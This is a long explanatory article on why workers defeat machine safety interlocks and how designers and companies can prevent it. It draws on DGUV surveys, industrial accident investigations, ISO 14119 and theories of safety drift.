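### What operators gain

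Guards get in the way most when the work is not routine. Someone setting up a lathe wants to watch the tool approach the metal, and the guard may block the view. Someone clearing a jam may need to see the machine move to find out what is wrong, but opening the door stops it.

DGUV's researchers asked about this in two surveys in 2004. The general survey collected 940 short questionnaires, mostly from inspectors and company safety specialists. The other was a long questionnaire that inspectors filled in when they found a defeated device or someone at the plant pointed one out. People answering the general survey gave 1,605 reasons for defeat, which DGUV sorted as follows:

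| Reason | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or performance | 226 | 14% |
| Awkward design of the machine or guard | 177 | 11% |
| Making particular operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
| Simpler or easier work | 122 | 8% |
| Higher output | 118 | 7% |
| Not knowing or thinking about the danger | 99 | 6% |
| Ignoring or underestimating the risk | 80 | 5% |
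| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

Saving time and increasing output account for 43% of the reasons operators defeat interlocks, and misjudging the danger accounts for only 11%. Operators therefore mostly defeat interlocks to work faster rather than because they feel protected, so most defeat is not risk compensation.

The operators of the 202 machines gave similar answers. About a quarter said that defeating the interlock made the work faster. The other main benefit was a better view of the work, although the study's figures for this range from 12% to about a quarter. About 9% said they couldn't do the job any other way. In 68 cases, someone estimated how much longer it would take to clear a fault with the guard working. The average was 59% longer, but the estimates ranged from no difference to 600%, so a few very high ones pull the average up.

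People had defeated the protection on half of the machines for setting up and on half for automatic running, with some overlap. In 69% of cases, nobody restored the protection for automatic running after defeating it for another task, so a guard removed for ten minutes of setting up can stay off for the whole production run.

Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, blames most defeat on safety concepts that don't suit the way people have to operate the machine. The 2006 study supports this only in part. On 30% to 40% of the machines whose safety devices people had defeated for setting up or automatic running, there was no safe way to do the task without defeating a device. On the rest there was a safe way, though it may have been slow, and people defeated the device anyway.

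Operators also thought defeat was less dangerous than inspectors did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the average danger rating was 2.5 for operators and 4.2 for inspectors and safety specialists. DGUV explains that operators work on a defeated machine day after day without an accident and conclude that none will happen, much as drivers do in the zero-risk model. But inspectors were told in the questionnaire to guess the operator's answers if they couldn't ask. Operators answered that part themselves in only 70 of the 202 cases, while inspectors filled it in for 96, mostly without an operator's help, so some of the operator ratings are inspectors' guesses. The gap is probably real, though, because the ratings did not differ significantly according to whether company staff took part.

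According to nearly 60% of the answers, the company tolerated operators defeating interlocks, and according to 14%, it expected them to. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it, and in ten the machine had come with the means to do it, such as a key or a code.

### Is it 37% of machines or 37% of devices?

The study is best known for its 37% figure, but sources disagree about what that figure measures. A DGUV press release says that protective devices are defeated on at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) applies the study's figures to protective equipment instead of machines.

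The questionnaire shows that the press release is wrong. Respondents estimated what percentage of the *protective devices* on machines were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. Their average estimates were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%.

The difference between the share of safety devices defeated and the share of machines affected matters because most machines have more than one device. Suppose ten machines have three devices each, and workers have defeated 11 of the 30, or 37%. Those 11 could be on as few as four machines or spread over all ten.

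Describing the survey as the view of about 1,000 experts is also generous. Around 65% of the 940 people were inspectors or safety specialists. The others were people from companies who were attending training courses, and the study doesn't describe their jobs further. The company safety specialists, who probably know their own plants best, gave lower estimates that add up to 32%.

### The later survey

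DGUV's institute for occupational safety repeated the exercise with an online survey, which ran until the summer of 2022 and drew 839 responses. Most came from safety specialists. At first sight there is less defeat than before:

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Metalworking | All |
| What people estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
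| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

The totals can't show a decline because they measure different things in different industries. DGUV's later estimate for wood and metal companies, 39.6% of machines, is the most comparable to the 2006 figure. It is slightly higher, but it counts machines instead of devices and includes woodworking.

Even with identical questions, the surveys would have been hard to compare, because people chose whether to answer. The researchers recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertising. Suppose half of all safety specialists look after plants where workers have defeated 10% of the machines, and the other half look after equally large plants where the figure is 40%. The true average is 25%. If specialists from the worse plants are twice as likely to respond, the survey average will be 30%. If they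 are half as likely, it will be 20%. Two surveys could therefore show a fall of a third even if the true average had not changed.

In the later survey, 57% of respondents thought people were defeating safety devices on fewer machines than ten years earlier. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nearly a quarter of the respondents had no more than ten years' professional experience, and many of the others were judging a problem that it was their job to reduce.

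Measuring a trend would take two counts of real machines, chosen the same way each time. The 2006 researchers rejected a full count because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. But a random sample of 1,000 machines would be enough to estimate a rate of 37% to within about three percentage points. The visits would have to be unannounced, because most people could quickly undo the tampering.

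### What managers know

Half of the respondents in the later survey (50.7%) said that workers had defeated a device with a superior's knowledge, and only 17% could rule it out. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance of defeat and both defeat and accidents. Where managers tolerated defeat, an estimated 33% of machines were defeated, compared with 23% elsewhere, and 37% of respondents knew of an accident caused by defeat, compared with 18% elsewhere.

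Tolerance plausibly leads operators to defeat devices more often, since they have less reason to hold back if they expect no reprimand. But the question was whether a superior had been *aware* of a defeated device, which doesn't establish tolerance, because a manager may find out and put a stop to it. A manager may also find out because of an accident, so the link with accidents may partly run from the accident to the manager's knowledge.

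According to the survey report, everyone who considered defeat acceptable, at least in exceptional cases, worked in or for a company with fewer than 50 employees. That can't be right, because 18.6% of respondents considered it acceptable and only 14% came from companies of that size. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item about the survey, mentions about 10,000 injuries a year from defeat. The survey can't have produced that number by itself, because it asked only whether an accident or near miss had ever happened.

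Together, the two surveys are good evidence that operators often defeat interlocks, especially when setting up machines and clearing faults. They give only a weak indication of how often this happens, and they don't show whether it is becoming rarer.

### The car that wouldn't start

Most American cars of the 1974 model year had an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had fastened their belts. Some drivers defeated it because they didn't want to wear a belt. Others just wanted to move the car a few metres, or had put a bag of shopping on the passenger seat, which could trigger the seat sensor as a passenger would. People buckled the belt behind them and left it there, or disconnected the wiring.

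Despite this, the device seems to have worked fairly well. Leon Robertson, who later criticised Peltzman's study, observed drivers of 1974 cars wearing belts about twice as often as drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But the interlock annoyed so many people that in October 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring it, or from requiring a belt warning to sound for more than eight seconds.

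An estimate of the actual effect that accounted only for disconnected wires would have left this out. A designer also has to consider whether people who tolerate a device will continue to.

### Barcodes on the door frame

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug before giving it. A computer checks both against the prescription and warns of a mismatch, which should prevent the nurse from giving a drug to the wrong patient.

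*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause, based on observations of nurses at work, interviews with staff and computer records. The causes included soaked, chewed or missing wristbands, dead scanner batteries, failed wireless connections and drugs without barcodes. Because patients were still waiting for their medicine, some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or door frames, or carried them on a ring on their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands.

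Scanning a patient's barcode from a door frame creates the same electronic record as scanning the patient's wristband, although nobody has checked who is in the bed. A hospital that judged the system by its scanning rate would see excellent compliance even if staff were skipping this check.

Nurses overrode warnings for 10.3% of the medications they recorded. Some of these overrides may have been justified, because the warning was wrong or there was an emergency, so the figure is not a rate of defeat. Koppel and colleagues describe how the workarounds could lead to wrong drugs, doses and times, but they did not measure how many patients were harmed.

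### A password at Sterigenics

At the Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, workers sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a gas that burns in air at any concentration above 2.6%. After each cycle, a pump removed about 60% of the gas from the chamber, and "gas washes" with nitrogen or air removed most of the rest. Workers could safely open the door a little only after these washes, because opening it also opened a duct to a pollution-control device with an open flame.

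On 19 August 2004, technicians were looking for a fault in one of the chambers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Sterigenics* (2006), describes how they ran a final test cycle with 125 pounds of gas. The test went well, and they were eager to get the chamber back into production. Because there were no products inside to hold any gas, they believed the pump had already removed the dangerous part of the gas, and they asked their supervisor for permission to skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and gave one of them the password.

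About 50 pounds of gas was still in the chamber, consistent with the pump having removed 60% of 125 pounds. When the technician opened the door, the gas flowed to the flame, ignited and exploded back through the duct. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers, but nobody was there at the time.

The override was authorised, so it was closer to a bypass than to a defeat. But a bypass needs some other protection in its place, and here there was none. The plant had no instrument that measured the gas concentration in the chamber. The password ensured that a supervisor agreed to the override, but the supervisor had made the same mistake as the technicians.

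### A cold vessel at Bayer

The 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, began with a similar belief. The plant made the insecticide methomyl and broke down what was left over in a tank of hot solvent called the residue treater. At about 135 °C, methomyl decomposed as fast as it came in. In a cooler tank it would build up, and heating the tank could then set off a runaway reaction.

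The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes a plant where interlocks kept the feed valve shut unless the tank was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and the liquid was circulating. When operators restarted the plant after a long shutdown, they bypassed the temperature interlock, which some of them were used to doing. Programmers working on the new control system had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The staff also skipped filling the tank with clean solvent and heating it.

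They had no fixed deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running down, and so was the supply of fresh solvent, which this part of the plant helped to recover. The operators also thought there would be little methomyl in the system so early in a restart, but the liquid entering the tank was up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice what the designers had allowed for. Laboratory samples from an earlier stage had shown too much methomyl, but the staff were busy with faulty equipment and didn't look at the results.

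The feed started at about 4 a.m. on 28 August. By early evening the tank was almost a third full and no hotter than 65 °C. It exploded at about 10:35 p.m., killing two workers whom the control room had sent to find out why the pressure was rising. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

A working temperature interlock would have kept the valve shut and prevented methomyl from building up in the tank. But some operators habitually bypassed it, presumably because earlier restarts had gone well and each one made the next bypass seem safer. Researchers have proposed theories of gradual drift to explain how such habits form. Accident reports can't show how often people bypass an interlock without harm, because investigators seldom examine a restart that goes well.

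### What Chernobyl's operators had broken

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that the operators in the Bayer case had too little training on the new control system, worked from unapproved procedures and had to cope with missing and broken valves, so the case is not simply one of careless operators. The investigations of Chernobyl show how wrong an initial judgment of operators can be.

On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until backup generators took over. They had switched off several protective systems for the test. A power surge destroyed the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's nuclear agency, published its first report on the accident that year. The report relied on what Soviet experts had said at a meeting in Vienna and stressed the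 operators' rule violations.

The group's revised report, INSAG-7 (1992), put more emphasis on the reactor's design as a cause. When cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up, which made more steam. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase power at the bottom of the core, so the crew's attempt to do this may have helped destroy the reactor.

Some of the supposed violations broke no rule. The first report said the crew had run the reactor at a forbidden low power, but INSAG-7 found no such ban in the design, the regulations or the operating instructions. The crew had disabled the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's authorisation, as a step in the approved test procedure. In the terms used for machine guards, that was a bypass. INSAG-7 concluded that disabling the system had not affected how the accident began or developed.

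INSAG-7 did not clear the operators. They had departed from the test plan and left too few control rods in the core, which broke the rules. But nobody had properly explained to them that the reactor needed enough rods in the core to shut down safely.

An investigator who finds a disabled safety system therefore has to check which rules applied that day, who gave permission, and what the operators could have known about the danger. It also matters who supplied the list of violations. At Vienna, some of the experts came from the Soviet institutions that had designed the reactor.

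## Designing safeguards that operators have little reason to defeat

Operators mostly defeat interlocks to get a job done, so a designer who wants an interlock to stay in use has to start with the jobs. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, puts the measures in order: take away the reason for defeat, then make defeat harder, then have the machine detect it. The design work goes like this:

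1. List every task in the machine's life, from commissioning to cleaning.
2. Ask whether someone can do each task with the safeguard working.
3. Score what they would gain by defeating it.
4. Redesign the machine to remove the gain.
5. Only then make the safeguard harder to defeat.

Designers can easily skimp on the first step because they tend to picture the machine making parts, but the problems start when it jams. If the customer's specification leaves out setting up, fault-finding or cleaning, DGUV expects the manufacturer to find out how people will do these tasks. Operators are the obvious people to ask, but in 52% of the cases in DGUV's 2006 study they had no say in which machine the company bought.

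A machine that seldom jams gives operators fewer reasons to open its door, and if the designer can remove a hazard altogether, the machine needs no guard against it.

### The assessment matrix

IFA, DGUV's institute for occupational safety, developed a matrix for the second and third steps, and ISO 14119, the international standard on guard interlocks, includes it. The assessor takes one safeguard at a time and fills in a row for each task. As IFA's *A new app* (2018) explains, two questions come first:

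- Does the chosen operating mode permit the task?
- Can someone do the task without defeating the safeguard?

If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, whatever the rest of the row shows. If both are yes, the assessor ranks what people would gain from defeating the safeguard, such as faster work or a better view. Even a slight gain counts as an incentive, and the designer should look for a way to remove it. IFA's *MaSeM*, a free web version, works for machines still being designed or already in use, but the assessor has to know how people operate the machine.

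Some machines fail on the second question alone. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, recalls at least two that their protective devices had made unusable. The 2006 study puts such machines at 30% to 40% of those defeated, but they may be more common. Its technical chapter counts 60 of them among the 100 machines defeated in automatic running, and 63 among the 82 defeated in special modes such as setting up.

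Where a safe method existed, operators of machining centres mostly complained that the guard blocked their view, while operators of computer-controlled lathes and milling machines mostly complained that it slowed them down during automatic running. A designer who checked only whether a safe method existed would have approved all of these machines.

### A milling machine, before and after

One of the study's cases is a computer-controlled milling machine, built in 2001, that finished large moulds to within a hundredth of a millimetre. In automatic mode it ran only with the door closed. Its other mode, setting mode, let it run with the door open but limited the spindle to 50 rpm.

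Before each job, the operator had to find the zero point, the position from which the machine measures its movements, by steering the cutter until it touched the metal. This spot was inside a recess in the mould, where nobody could see it well enough through the window. The operator could see it with the door open, but the cutter broke on contact unless it was turning at 5,000 rpm or more. So a metal tongue stayed permanently in the door switch, which let the machine run at full speed with the door open during any task.

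The standard for such machines already allowed a third mode, in which the door stays open, the spindle turns and the cutter travels more slowly than in automatic running, and the machine moves only while the operator holds down an enabling switch. The table shows the matrix for the machine with and without this mode. The scores are illustrative, with 0 for no gain from defeating the safeguard, + for a slight gain and ++ for a large one.

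| Task | Machine | Possible without defeat? | Better view | Faster work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the zero point | Original | No | ++ | ++ | Unsafe |
| Finding the zero point | With third mode | Yes | 0 | + | Slight incentive |
| Automatic cutting | Original | Yes | + | 0 | Slight incentive |
| Automatic cutting | With third mode | Yes | + | 0 | Slight incentive |
| Changing the mould | Original | Yes | 0 | 0 | No incentive |
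| Changing the mould | With third mode | Yes | 0 | 0 | No incentive |

Only one task changes, but that task gave the operator a reason to put the tongue in the switch, which also removed the protection during about five hours of cutting. Putting the tongue in would still bring a slight gain, because the operator would not have to hold the switch and move slowly.

The speed limit has to suit the tool. If the third mode capped the spindle at 1,000 rpm, the cutter would still break and finding the zero point would still be unsafe. The same study lists four lathe jobs that need between 500 and more than 1,000 rpm with the door open, but the standards allowed 50 rpm. One of these jobs, polishing with an emery board, takes both hands, so the operator can't hold an enabling switch.

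Another option in the study was to have the machine find the zero point with a touch probe. Writing a new program for each one-off mould would have cost too much, and the probe might not have been accurate enough. A camera inside the machine would get dirty and would not show depth. The third mode needed a new controller, which the company should have ordered with the machine.

The company wanted a fourth mode, like the third but without the enabling switch. DGUV accepts this only where no other solution works, because operators who have such a mode often end up using it for everything. To illustrate how much that matters, suppose an invented group of these machines would injure 100 people if no interlock worked, 20 of them while finding the zero point, and that a closed door prevents every injury.

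| What operators do | Injuries |
|---|---|
| Half the machines have a permanently defeated door switch | 50 |
| A special mode prevents 60% of injuries while in use; operators use it only to find the zero point, and defeat falls to 10% of machines | 17 |
| Operators leave every machine in the special mode all day | 40 |

Most of the improvement is gone in the last row, even though nobody has defeated a safeguard. A special mode protects less, but people are more likely to keep it. The designer still has to stop it from replacing the stronger protection.

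### Making defeat harder

Engineers were designing safeguards to resist tampering long before electrical interlocks. Early steam locomotives had safety valves that a driver could screw or hold down to get more pressure, at the risk of bursting the boiler. In the 1850s, the British engineer John Ramsbottom designed one that resisted such tampering. A bar lay across two valves, held down by a single spring between them, and one end of the bar served as a handle. Pushing the handle down pressed on the nearer valve but lifted the bar off the farther one, which let the steam out. Pulling the handle up released the nearer valve.

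Drivers still had a reason to tamper with the two-valve design, since more pressure meant more power. But the obvious way to hold one valve shut, using the handle, opened the other, and drivers could use the same handle to check that neither valve had stuck. Railways used the design widely, though that does not show how much tampering it prevented.

A door switch with a separate tongue has no such protection. The 2006 study recorded 126 answers about how people had defeated a safeguard, and 92 of them involved the switch:

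| Method | Answers | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing the door's own tongue and putting it in the switch | 40 | Screws that nobody can undo |
| Fooling the switch with some other object | 23 | A coded switch |
| Removing the switch from its place | 21 | Hidden mounting, or screws that nobody can undo |
| Inserting a spare tongue | 8 | A coded switch |

A coded switch responds only to its own matching tongue. It would have prevented only 31 of the 92 cases, because the most common method used the matching tongue in the wrong place. One-way screws would help more. According to DGUV's guide, switch manufacturers supply them, but machine manufacturers usually don't use them. Hidden mounting has the drawback that it also gets in the way of the people who assemble and maintain the machine.

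Spare tongues may be more common than the eight answers suggest. Switch manufacturers privately told the study's researchers that they sold considerably more tongues than switches. DGUV's guide forbids manufacturers from delivering a machine with a spare tongue.

An operator must open the door to take out a finished part. With a plausibility check, the control system stops the machine if it makes part after part and the switch never registers an open door. This could detect all four methods in the table, as long as the operator can't change that part of the program.

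A plausibility check also makes defeat a repeated task, because the operator would have to imitate the door again for every part. An ordinary switch has to be fooled only once, and doing so saves time every day. If defeat saves three minutes a day, the operator recovers the average 12 minutes' work in four days, and even three hours' work, the most in the 2006 study, in 60. If it saves five seconds a day, recovering that time takes 144 days for the average job and almost six years for the longest. Making an ordinary switch slower to defeat can therefore deter someone with little to gain, but it only delays someone with a lot to gain.

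### What the standards and the law require

The current version of ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers the choice of interlocks and measures against foreseeable defeat. Europe adopted it unchanged in March 2025. *Defeating of safeguards*, by the Austrian machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, refers designers to clause 8 for ways to make defeat harder, mainly coding, concealment, permanent fastening and checks by the control system.

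The new edition also adds trapped-key interlocks as a fifth type of device. *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices* (2025) explains that these devices hold or release keys so that people must work in a fixed order. For example, the key that opens a gate may come free only when someone has switched the machine off. A duplicate key could defeat the interlock, so the standard includes rules on coding and copying keys. An amendment in June 2026 made only editorial changes.

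ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. When estimating a risk, they must also allow for the possibility that people will defeat the safeguard. For the milling machine, this would mean assuming that someone will open the door to see the cutter.

Both standards are voluntary, but European law contains similar duties. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires machines to be safe under foreseeable misuse. According to IBF Solutions, guards must not be easy to bypass, must block the view of the work as little as possible and, where possible, must let people change tools and do maintenance without disabling them. The firm adds that a manufacturer who learns that customers regularly defeat a safeguard will have to find out why and, if necessary, act.

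Following a standard normally helps a manufacturer show that a machine meets the law, but only once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* reported in August 2026 that a lawsuit by ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, over free access to standards was blocking the listing of the new ISO 14119.

The rule against easy bypassing has not been enough to prevent it. The Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces, already contained the rule, yet three-quarters of the machines with defeated safeguards in the 2006 study carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a machine complies with European law. The researchers suspected that the Directive may even have encouraged defeat after it became binding in 1995, because manufacturers who were unsure how to comply just enclosed their machines. They couldn't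 test this because they had no comparable sample of machines whose safeguards were intact.

### A trial in four Quebec companies

ISO 14119's matrix is mainly for designers. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, tested a longer version for companies that already have the machines. It lists 72 incentives for bypassing safeguards, including poor visibility, time pressure and managers who ignore bypassing. The user marks each one as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant effect on a particular task.

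Five safety specialists at four companies applied the tool to 37 activities on 18 machines over about two months. People were bypassing safeguards in 20 of the activities. The specialists chose the machines and concentrated on those where they knew of a problem, so 20 out of 37 is not an estimate of how often people bypass safeguards in general. The most common incentives for bypassing were related to productivity.

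The researchers report 82% satisfaction with the tool, which is the average share of "yes" answers to six questions, such as whether the tool was easy to use. The figure comes from about 22 answers, with one questionnaire per company and two unclear answers left out. The researchers who had designed the tool were there to help people use it. The specialists answered before anyone had acted on the results, so they were guessing when they said the tool helps prevent defeat.

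A more serious weakness is that the tool's "probability of bypassing" hardly predicts anything. Its first input is whether people already bypass the safeguard. In the published results, every safeguard that people bypass is rated "high" or "significant", every one they could bypass but don't is rated "moderate", and the rest are rated "low". A light curtain with 40 incentives to defeat it during maintenance was rated "moderate", and so was a lathe guard with one.

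The separate incentives are more informative. The table counts the activities for which specialists marked two of them.

| Incentive | Safeguard bypassed (20 activities) | Not bypassed (17 activities) |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires removing the safeguard | 17 | 5 |
| The safeguard is easy to disable | 11 | 13 |

People bypassed safeguards more often in activities marked as requiring their removal, but not more often where bypassing was easier. One company contributed eight of the 20 bypassed activities, all marked as requiring removal, but without that company the first row would still be 9 of 12 against 5 of 17. The comparison favours removing the reason to bypass a safeguard over making it harder to bypass. However, the specialists knew which safeguards people were bypassing when they filled in the tool, and this may have led them to mark removal as necessary.

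### Removing the motive or raising the barrier

Neither the 2006 study nor the Quebec trial measured how often people defeated a safeguard before and after a redesign. The rest of the evidence comes from comparisons of different kinds of safeguard or from the opinions of safety specialists.

In DGUV's later survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 15% said this of light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices being less of a hindrance. That is plausible, since a light barrier doesn't block the view and nobody has to open it. But light barriers may also be harder to defeat than a door switch, or less common.

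Fixed guards are a better test of whether making a guard hard to remove works, because taking one off usually means undoing several awkward screws. Even so, 32% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeat fixed guards, which made up 101 of the 279 defeated safeguards in the 2006 study. Being hard to remove doesn't stop people from defeating a guard that gets in their way, but it may make this less common, since the figure for movable guards is higher.

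The specialists themselves have more faith in barriers to defeat. When asked what helps most to prevent defeat, 72% chose "intelligent" safeguards, a category that includes control systems that detect defeat, and 54% chose safeguards that are harder to defeat. Only 42% chose safeguards that are easier to work with. This may be because safety specialists have to deal with defeated safeguards but don't have to do the operators' work, such as finding the zero point.

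The stronger argument for starting with the motive is that making a safeguard harder to defeat doesn't help operators do a task that the safeguard prevents. If the milling machine had had a coded, hidden switch and no third mode, the company would still have needed to find the zero point. According to the 2006 study, people in this position can be expected to find another way to defeat the safeguard. They may also get it removed openly, as American drivers did when Congress ended the requirement for seat belt interlocks. Once a safe method exists and takes only a few seconds longer, a modest barrier may be enough.

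To measure the effects of a suitable special mode and a better-protected switch, researchers could randomly assign similar machines to receive one, the other, both or neither, then inspect them without warning a year later. If people defeated safeguards on 37% of the unchanged machines and 20% of the altered ones, about 110 machines in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

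## Detecting the loss of safety margins during operation

A safeguard that suits the work when a plant opens may not suit it ten years later. Managers cut maintenance budgets, operators find quicker ways to restart a process, and the people who knew the reason for a rule leave. Each change can be sensible on its own, and most do no harm, so a loss of protection may go unnoticed until an accident. To detect the loss sooner, a company has to know which changes matter and keep records that reveal them.

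### How sensible choices use up a margin

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents the best-known model of how work loses its safety margins. In the model, work moves within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work toward the safety boundary.

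People also vary how they do a job from day to day. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Under pressure from two sides, these random variations add up to a drift.

The safety boundary is hard to see in many hazardous plants because they have several layers of protection, and breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts people in other departments are taking.

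Suppose a dangerous fault arises once a month in a plant where four people each make an independent check that catches 90% of faults. One fault in 10,000 gets past all four, or about one every 830 years. Someone who stops doing their check to save time can argue that, with the other three in place, a fault will still get through only once every 83 years. If three of the four people reason this way, a fault gets through about every ten months.

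Rasmussen finds this pattern in the capsizing of a car ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable helped create the conditions for the accident. The people who made them worked in different places, were trying to save time or money, and could not see the whole situation. He argues that competitive pressure gradually produces such accidents, and that preventing the immediate cause would probably only have delayed one until something else triggered it.

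That last claim is almost impossible to test. Rasmussen's model is also a diagram without units, so it can't predict how fast a margin will shrink. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the diagram into a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes would be enough to cause it, but not how strong they are in real companies.

Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a wider safety margin too, and cites antilock brakes as an example, although their small benefit has other good explanations. Safety campaigns counter drift only while they continue. He thinks the most promising approach is to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it.

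### Challenger and the Black Hawks

People can also stop treating evidence of danger as a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they diagnosed the problem and tried to fix it, for example with heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

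At each review, reviewers compared the latest evidence with what had been accepted at the previous one, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. If reviewers accept 10% more damage each time, the limit rises to 2.6 times its original level after ten reviews.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she expected to find misconduct when she began her research, which covered 122,000 pages of NASA material. But *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) rejects the usual story that managers knowingly overrode their engineers to keep to the schedule. A new preface in Vaughan (2015) describes a similar process before the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

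Scott Snook based his theory of practical drift on a military accident. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). Snook argues that groups gradually replace official procedures with methods that suit their own work. This does little harm while the groups seldom depend on one another. When they suddenly have to, each assumes the others are following the official procedures.

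*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes a handover that controllers on a radar plane routinely skipped for helicopters. The controller who guided an aircraft to the no-fly zone was supposed to hand it over to a colleague when it entered. Helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone and soon left, so the original controller kept them. On the day of the accident, they flew deep into the zone. The zone's own controller did not know they were there, and nobody warned the fighter pilots.

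Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues object that crews did not normally hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. They infer that the habit probably developed because it saved work. The crews had no written procedure for helicopters, so the habit did not depart from one.

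The two cases need different checks. NASA's growing tolerance was on paper, so someone could have found it by comparing the current limit with the original one. Someone would have had to watch the radar crews work to discover their habit.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

A common objection to these theories is that drift is easy to see only after an accident. Investigators know which shortcut mattered and can trace its history, while the people involved saw many small changes, most of them harmless or useful. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified more than 130 mistakes, but an equally thorough search of a successful operation might find dozens too.

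Suppose 300 of 1,000 plants habitually bypass an interlock, and in one year three of them have a serious accident, as does one of the other 700. The accident rate is then 1% a year at the plants that bypass, seven times the rate at the others. Habitual bypassing will appear in three of the four accident reports, which makes it look like an obvious warning. But the other 297 plants that bypass had no serious accident, and their managers may conclude that the habit is safe.

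Where accidents are rare, Rasmussen argues against relying on them to measure safety. A building firm can track its safety by counting injuries, but a nuclear plant has to find problems before a meltdown. To show that the plant would be safe, its designers had to make assumptions about how people would run it. Operators can check whether those assumptions hold without knowing which accident might follow if they don't. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen calls for designers to state such assumptions more explicitly and communicate them better to the people who run the plant.

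A plant's safety analysis includes assumptions about how often a safeguard will have to act, how long repairs will take and which functions nobody may override. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) gives examples of such assumptions from the oil and gas industry and warns that they sometimes conflict with the plant's maintenance schedule.

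*Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) describes a case that shows this kind of check can find a problem before an accident. A small refinery had a safeguard that shut down a heater when its fuel gas pressure fell too low. The design team assumed this would happen about once in 30 years. Budget cuts later lengthened the gas filter's maintenance interval from three months to a year. Filters clogged, and the heater shut down five times in five years. The safeguard itself had not changed, and staff tested it regularly. An auditor found the problem by looking at the maintenance records.

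The safeguard faced 30 times as many demands as assumed, so the refinery could expect 30 times as many accidents from its failure. The refinery could have suspected the original assumption before the fifth shutdown, because if it had been right, the chance of two or more shutdowns in five years was only about 1 in 80.

Checking assumptions can't reveal a problem that the designers never considered, so companies also need to take near misses and complaints seriously. Helicopter pilots testified that six months before the Black Hawk shootdown, they had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. They said they had also asked for radios that could reach the fighters, but they didn't get them until after the accident.

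### The arithmetic of a defeated safeguard

A safeguard that fails once in every 100 demands reduces risk 100-fold. If people defeat it 5% of the time, it fails on all the demands that arise during that 5% and on 1% of the others:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The safeguard now fails on 5.95% of demands, so it reduces risk about 17-fold. In general, if p is the chance that a working safeguard fails and d is the share of time it is out of action, it fails on a fraction d + (1 − d) × p of demands. The table gives the risk reduction for two safeguards.

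| Time defeated | Per year | Fails once in 100 demands | Fails once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 9 hours | 91-fold | 500-fold |
| 1% | 88 hours | 50-fold | 91-fold |
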